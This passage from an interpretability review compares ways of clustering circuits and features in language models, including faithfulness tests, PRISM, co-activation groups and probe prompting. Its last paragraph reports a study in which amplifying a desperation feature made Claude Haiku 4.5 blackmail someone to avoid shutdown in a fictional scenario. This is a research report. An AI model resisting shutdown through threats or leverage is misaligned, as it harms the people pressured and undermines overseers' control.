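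This account of how the clusters differ is specific, but it comes from one circuit per cluster. Franco and colleagues found that intervening on ACC++ signals generally affects the task more than intervening on random ones. They did not remove the second-item signal alone to test whether performance drops only on BABA prompts.

They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, even though the languages used mostly the same heads and MLP layers. Circuit similarity between languages correlated with how similar their grammar was (0.83) and how closely related they were (0.88). In Gemma 2 2B, these correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

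These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages. Three include English, the only one of the four languages that is not a Romance language. The high values could therefore reflect little more than a difference between English circuits and the rest. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. A test with a dozen languages from several families would be much more informative.

### One faithful circuit can hide two mechanisms

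Researchers usually find a task's circuit without clustering the prompts. They score every connection between components on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked connections. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that averaging assumes every prompt uses the same mechanism, and that the usual check cannot detect when this assumption is wrong.

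That check is circuit faithfulness, the measure Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits. Here the behaviour is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and an ablated connection takes the value it has on an altered prompt. A score below zero means the circuit does worse than no circuit.

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was addition. The other was questions about boxes, in which the model reads what each of two labelled boxes contains and then has to name the object in one of them. They found one circuit for each task and one for an equal mixture, keeping 5% of the model's connections each time:

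| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does well on both, and there is no sign in its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

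The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections but performs addition equally well. More than half of a circuit's connections can therefore change without loss of faithfulness, but clustering with a distance based on shared connections would count all of those changes as differences.

Mixing does not always have this effect. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder attribution method on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on box questions.

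### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A single task might also hide several mechanisms. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by replacing names with labels like "Person X", asking about a different box in the list or rephrasing a sum. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

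| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Box questions | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most of the pairs behind the totals, 101 of them, come from the box questions. A typical one-way case comes from Qwen2.5 7B with lists of eight boxes. On questions about the last box, the first-box circuit scores 0.27, while the last-box circuit scores 0.93. On questions about the first box, the last-box circuit works better than the first-box circuit.

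One-way transfer is hard to interpret. The circuit that transfers may include the other circuit's mechanism plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The circuit that fails to transfer may also just be incomplete because it leaves out connections that its own variant rarely needs.

The two name orders in GPT-2 are one of these one-way pairs. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores only 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. A slower method that ablates each connection directly shows the same asymmetry. With that method, the BABA circuit scores 0.93 on ABBA prompts, against 0.87 for the ABBA circuit, while the ABBA circuit scores 0.54 on BABA prompts, against 0.94 for the BABA circuit. One set of connections can therefore serve both of the clusters that Franco and colleagues found.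 This doesn't contradict their account, since the same connections could carry different signals, but the clean split in GPT-2 is not enough to show two wholly separate mechanisms.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, they include the change from names to "Person X" labels. The evidence is weaker for some pairs than for others. In the closest case, one shortfall was 5.9 percentage points, against a noise floor of 5.3. The noise floor is probably also too low, because it covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. That second choice matters, since circuits from two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58. Rai and colleagues could get a stricter floor by testing how well those two circuits transfer to each other's prompts.

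The most awkward result for clustering is that the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions. It was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and almost the same, 0.54, for pairs that transferred both ways.

### Clusters against random splits

Rai and colleagues then added a clustering step before the search for circuits, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their version works as follows:

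1. Score every connection on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total score, and ignore the rest.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marks to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, then find a separate circuit for each group.

When the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. This is an easy test, because an arithmetic problem and a sentence about Mary and John differ in almost every way.

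Variants of the same task are harder to cluster. The rule for choosing the number of groups typically returned 10 when there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set it to the number of variants. Someone exploring an unfamiliar task would not know that number.

For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions, the clusters matched the variants well. All the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99% of the box questions fell into clusters made up mostly of one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. But clusters can differ in wording without differing in mechanism, so Rai and colleagues also tested the circuits they found for each cluster. If the clusters capture two mechanisms, some circuits should be faithful only to the first variant and others only to the second.

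As a control, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. The clusters showed a clear two-block pattern in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while the random splits showed a boundary in two pairs. In pairs that transferred one way or both ways, clustering had no consistent advantage over random splits.

The difference between four boundaries from clusters and two from random splits is small. If clusters and random splits were equally likely to show a boundary, clusters would come out at least this far ahead about 30% of the time. The two boundaries from random splits show that circuits can appear to specialise even when the prompts are grouped at random, perhaps because a circuit found on fewer prompts happens to suit one variant better.

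In sequence completion, prompts can fall into different clusters without using different mechanisms. The model reads a repeated list of names and must give the next one. In the simplest variant, the previous name alone determines the answer, while the other variants require the model to look further back. In Llama, one cluster of 200 prompts contained 199 from the simplest variant. Yet the circuits for all the variants transferred in both directions, so the clustering reflected a real difference between the prompts that didn't require a different circuit.

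Franco and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random splits. The claim that GPT-2's circuits differ by name order hardly needs that check, because random groups would not line up with name order. But the comparison of typical circuits does need a control, because head 9 might also receive different signals on two prompts from the same cluster. Comparing many such pairs would show how unusual the negative similarity is.

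CircuitLens needs a control more, because its texts have no labels to compare the clusters with. An explainer model can probably find something in common among any 25 texts that activate the same feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues could split each feature's texts at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters, run the same explainer on them and compare the FADE scores. If the scores were equal, the circuits would have added nothing to the descriptions.

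### Coarse circuits and fine ones

Whether two circuits count as different also depends on the size of their parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. They kept the top 10% of units for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its prompts. They then ablated that circuit and measured the loss of accuracy.

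| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are nearly the same from prompt to prompt, but also across unrelated tasks. Neuron circuits are specific to a task but share very little between its prompts. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons. In their experiments, ablating a task circuit usually did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of the same kinds of unit, so the units in the circuits do matter.

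Franco and colleagues found that clusters matched the name orders and wordings better when they described circuits in finer detail, first by components, then by links between components, and then by links with directions. They take this as evidence that the signals carry important information. But finer units also record more about each prompt's content, which could also explain the better match. A neuron that responds to "Kelly" can recur only in prompts about Kelly, even if the model treats every name the same way.

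CircuitLens uses mostly fine-grained units, since many of its contributors are transcoder features. Its contributor sets may therefore overlap little between prompts even when a feature fires for the same reason, which would fit how its clustering split the colour feature. However, Li and Subramani studied circuits for whole tasks, and the circuits behind a single feature could be more consistent.

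The attribution method also affects which circuit is found. Two methods gave circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks from one of these methods had a similarity of 0.56. Anyone who clusters prompts by circuit should therefore check that another method gives similar groups.

### Many circuits for one task

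Another weakness in the assumption behind prompt clusters is that a model may contain several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can perform a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

For the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 connections in common.

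Chen and colleagues then looked for a core of essential connections. They found three, leading from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. When they banned all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate tasks, it found good circuits for each without the three connections. The core had looked essential only because the dataset mixed the two name orders, which is the kind of problem Rai and colleagues warn about.

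Finding a circuit that can do the task is weaker evidence than showing that the model normally uses that circuit. The search picks about a thousand connections from more than 32,000, and the resulting circuit only has to get one comparison between two names right. A stricter criterion leaves the search less freedom. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from the loose criterion, although the stricter one is still far from identifying a unique circuit.

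Attribution scores what contributed in an actual run, so it doesn't have to search for a subset that works. It can still be sensitive to details that should not matter. Chen and colleagues applied one attribution method to indirect-object prompts that differed only in their names, and it returned different circuits. If a model has several routes to the same answer, such details could determine which route contributes most on a given prompt. Clustering would then separate prompts that the model handles in equivalent ways, which may have happened with the sequence-completion clusters in Llama.

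## Grouping by meaning, co-activation and test prompts

Tracing circuits takes extra computation, and the resulting clusters can depend on cutoffs and the attribution method. As simpler alternatives, researchers can group a feature's texts by meaning, group components that tend to be active together, or group features by their responses to a few specially written prompts.

### Grouping texts by meaning

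The closest rival to CircuitLens is PRISM, which also divides the texts that activate one feature and describes each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) present it in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. It works as follows:

1. Run a large body of text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. Pick 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
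2. Convert each excerpt into an embedding, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Sort the embeddings into five groups with k-means.
3. From each group, show an explainer model the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, with the most active tokens marked.

PRISM keeps all five descriptions. It also measures how similar they are to one another and treats a feature with dissimilar descriptions as polysemantic.

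To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write 10 texts that fit it and compared the feature's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. Their main score, the AUC, is the chance that a written text activates the feature more than a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (FADE's clarity score rescales the same kind of probability.) They tested about 60 features in each of four models:

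| Features | PRISM, best of five descriptions | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The earlier method is Bills and colleagues' for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models. Output-Centric also uses the words a feature promotes.

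The first column favors PRISM because it uses the best of five descriptions from PRISM but only one from each earlier method. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions of other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of five was 0.65. The best of five irrelevant descriptions therefore scores as well as a single description from Bills and colleagues. PRISM's 0.85 is well above 0.65, so its descriptions carry information, but a typical PRISM description is about as good as a typical one from the earlier methods.

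The low scores for SAE features may be partly an artefact of the scoring. A sparse feature is inactive on many texts, so many comparisons are ties at zero. The formula as printed counts a tie as a loss, which could push the average below 0.5 even if the descriptions were no worse than random guesses. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features, but this scoring would put SAE features at a disadvantage.

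### Does meaning miss the cause?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that grouping by meaning ignores what made the feature fire. One of PRISM's examples shows how grouping by meaning could mislead. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron responds to several concepts.

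But the neuron might simply respond to "a" and "an", in phrases like "a dozen", "a week" and "a great experience". An embedding of 512 tokens mostly reflects the topic of the whole passage, so k-means would separate recipes from diaries even if the neuron fired for the same reason in both. The explainer would then describe the clusters differently because their topics differ, and a neuron with one grammatical function could look highly polysemantic.

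Grouping texts by meaning can also work better than grouping them by circuit. CircuitLens split the colour feature, apparently because white and green have different upstream features. An embedding model would probably have grouped these texts together, since they all involve colours.

Nobody seems to have compared CircuitLens and PRISM directly. The baselines for CircuitLens were Neuronpedia's descriptions and MaxAct*, neither of which clusters texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite PRISM and say it consistently beats earlier methods, although Output-Centric scored higher on the Gemma features. A fair comparison would use the same texts and explainer prompt for both methods and change only the grouping.

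It should also include a hybrid that masks the texts first and then groups the remaining words by meaning. Dreyer and colleagues tried the equivalent for images, cropping each picture to the relevant region before embedding it, and this did slightly better than PURE. If the hybrid did as well as CircuitLens, the contributor sets would be unnecessary for descriptions, though the masking would still require attribution.

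PRISM isn't clearly faster than CircuitLens. It takes about 9 minutes per feature on one A100, or 150 hours for 1,000 features, compared with about 8 hours for the input analysis in CircuitLens. However, the two figures cover different steps. PRISM's includes searching for texts and writing descriptions, and embedding and k-means probably account for little of its time.

Researchers can also group features, rather than texts, by meaning. Patel and colleagues call their supernode method naive because it ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the attributions between features. The method still found supernodes about rivers in Gemma 2 2B's graph for a prompt that did not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue the prompt, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features may have reflected the upcoming text.

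A more elaborate way of representing features doesn't necessarily group them better. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represented each of 2,048 SAE features by a graph of the words that occur together near its activations. They measured how often the features in a group had the same type of token, such as punctuation or letters. The graphs scored 0.760, and simple word counts scored 0.854. Grouping by decoder vectors scored 0.754, and the results suggest that all its groups had the same majority type. If so, putting every feature into one group would also have scored 0.754, only 0.006 less than the graphs.

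### Components that are active together

Co-activation is another signal that takes little compute to measure. If two components tend to be active on the same texts, they may be parts of the same mechanism. But they may instead just respond to the same upstream input, or add outputs that the rest of the model cancels. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether groups found this way affect the model's behavior.

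Xu ran 2,000 texts through each model and recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token in each text. A head counted as "on" for the half of the texts where this weight was highest. Xu then used logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. The fitted coefficients measure how strongly two heads' states are associated after accounting for the other heads, and Xu grouped the heads by applying spectral clustering to these coefficients.

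Xu tested a group by setting its heads' outputs to zero and comparing the damage with that from doing the same to five random sets of the same size. The artificial texts contain a repeated pattern for the model to continue.

| Model and texts | Heads in the group | Change in loss | Average change for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
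| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

A higher loss means worse predictions. All four groups in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B did more damage than the random sets. The effect was clearest for OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%.

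In Pythia on natural text, the loss barely changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the logit of the right word fell by 3.0. Xu recommends this logit as the main measure. That is risky because the loss could only stay so steady if the logits of other words also fell, cancelling much of the effect on the probabilities. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the group matters.

The choice of random heads also affects the results. For the artificial texts, Xu drew them from the same layers as the group, and the group's effect on the loss was only about two standard deviations from the random average. For the natural texts, the random heads seem to have come from anywhere in the model, and some gaps exceeded 50 standard deviations. The groups for the natural texts were in the first few layers, and early heads may matter more in general. Five random sets are too few for a reliable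 standard deviation.

Plausible clusters failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. On natural text, the groups of heads at first barely matched known types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token. They scored 0.006, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by which blocks the model had used and clustered the heads separately in each. One set now scored 0.191. Ten random divisions of the texts gave an average best score of 0.085, and none reached 0.191, so the structure was statistically significant by the usual standards.

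But zeroing the most isolated group in that set improved the model's predictions. The improvement was larger on texts outside the set, where the group should have mattered less. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise. A control that divides texts at random can show that a cluster isn't due to chance, but not that the model uses it.

Xu used the known head types to choose the number of clusters and to pick which group to test, so the successes don't show that co-activation alone can find working circuits. The results also don't apply directly to sparse features, for which the steering experiments on Gemma 2 9B described earlier gave mixed results.

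### Designing prompts to separate the explanations

Activations are more informative when researchers choose texts that distinguish between possible explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses this idea to form supernodes. The paper is the fuller version of the probe-prompting work mentioned in the discussion of ADAG.

They start with an attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five similar sentences about them, called probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature in the graph is most active in each probe, then applies fixed rules:

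- A feature that always peaks on the same content word, such as "Texas", stands for that word.
- A feature that peaks on several related content words stands for a concept.
- A feature that is active across much of every sentence stands for a relationship.
- A later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is" and "the" is named after the content word it seems to promote.

The method groups features with the same role and name into a supernode. One feature in layer 20 shows why several probes are necessary. On the Dallas prompt, it is active on "is", so it could be a feature for that word. In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so the method labels it as a feature for saying "capital". The method doesn't trace the feature's connections to choose this label, although it needed the attribution graph to select the feature.

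The same method could work for the violin feature. Comparing a probe that contains "violin" with one that contains "parcel" instead would show that the activation on "the" depends on the instrument. But it is difficult to know that instruments are worth varying. Prompts about facts make this easy because the question or answer names most of the relevant concepts.

### Swapping one answer for another

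To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma 2 2B give the answer to a different question. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. They ran this test on four kinds of fact:

| Answer requested | Pairs | Probe prompting | Random features | Most influential features |
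|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the supernodes. The last column shows results for the features with the most influence in the attribution graph, up to the same total influence as the supernodes. The supernodes beat both alternatives by a wide margin on states and books, so their success doesn't come just from changing many features or influential ones.

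The 72.8% is a best-case figure. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, adjusted the amplification strength if necessary, and counted a success if any attempt worked. Amplifying all three kinds at the default strength succeeded in 31.4% of pairs. Amplifying only state and capital features raised this to 43.6%, apparently because city features mainly represent the model's input rather than the output it should produce.

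The controls had fewer chances to succeed. The most influential features, for instance, were tested as a single set, with no combinations to choose from. The paper also gives 4.6% as the average success rate for random sets of features at the default strength, which doesn't fit with 0.7% for the best of several attempts. The two figures may use different scoring rules. Both are far below 31.4%, so the main result for states still holds.

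The results for paintings are much less convincing. The control with influential features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and on those its success rate of 7.1% was not reliably different from the supernodes' 16.1%. First names such as "Claude" also have many associations outside painting. One swap from Seurat to Monet counted as a success because "Claude" briefly became more likely, although "Georges" still dominated the continuation.

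On the state questions, intervening on random features removed the original answer in about 84% of pairs, compared with 93% for the supernodes. In ablation tests generally, a lost answer is therefore weak evidence that a group of features is meaningful, at least when the interventions are this strong. A particular new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to appear by chance.

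### Human supernodes do as much with less

Birardi and Paulo could compare their supernodes with human-labeled ones on only one graph, the Dallas prompt. For each of the other 49 states, they tried to change the model's answer to "Austin". Their supernodes succeeded for 40 states and the human-labeled ones for 38. When they shuffled the human labels among the features, no swap worked, so the labels identify which features to amplify.

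The automatic method needed to amplify an average of 96.5 features per attempt to get this result, while the human version amplified 4 and also worked at lower strengths. The four features are more useful for understanding the circuit. Both versions used the automatic labels to suppress the starting state's features, so the comparison tests the human labels only for the Texas features.

Birardi and Paulo did not compare their method with another automatic grouping, such as ADAG's. Their test would work for any grouping, so such a comparison could show whether attribution profiles add anything to activations on well-chosen prompts. All four kinds of fact have the same simple structure, with one intermediate step between question and answer. The rules depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French words.

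### When features look alike but act differently

Even careful use of activations can miss what a feature does. Goel and colleagues studied two "green" features, only one of which affects the model's answer about the colour of grass. Their connections to later features explain the difference. The feature that affects the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green", while the other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes.

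To find these connections, Goel and colleagues used target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, which Ameisen and colleagues had introduced in *Circuit Tracing*:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

$V_{ij}$ is the connection from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and it depends only on the weights. $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the typical activation of $i$ when $j$ is active, weighted toward places where $j$ is strongest.

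Suppose a green feature has a fixed connection of 0.9 to a feature that is never active at the same time, and one of 0.4 to a feature for colour codes. If the green feature's weighted average activation is 3.0 when the colour-code feature is active, the second connection has a TWERA of 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2. The first has a TWERA of zero, even though its fixed value is larger.

This removes accidental connections like the one between the "all" feature and "Penh" that WeightLens had to discard. But TWERA depends on the texts used for the averages, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider a drawback because they want weight-based descriptions that don't depend on a dataset.

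The ranking test that Goel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, also shows how much the connections help by themselves. Each group had three to five candidates, and the score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature}-1}{\text{number of candidates}-1}$$

so lower is better.

| Evidence shown for each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
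| Top texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Later features helped more than promoted words did, but only modestly. The correct feature's average rank among the four candidates improved from 2.4 (a score of 0.457) to 2.1 (0.381), while guessing would give 2.5. If the scores varied between the ten groups as much as random guesses do, each average score would have a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the 0.076 improvement. The comparison is more precise than that because it uses the same groups each time, but it needs repeating on a larger sample.

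The connections may be most useful for deciding which prompt to test next. Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green because the second feature's connections pointed to colour codes. Someone who had seen only a list of texts about green would probably not have thought to try that prompt.

They used the same approach on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in a fictional scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Several candidate features activated most strongly on similar texts and promoted similar words, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail the person, while amplifying any of the others had no effect.
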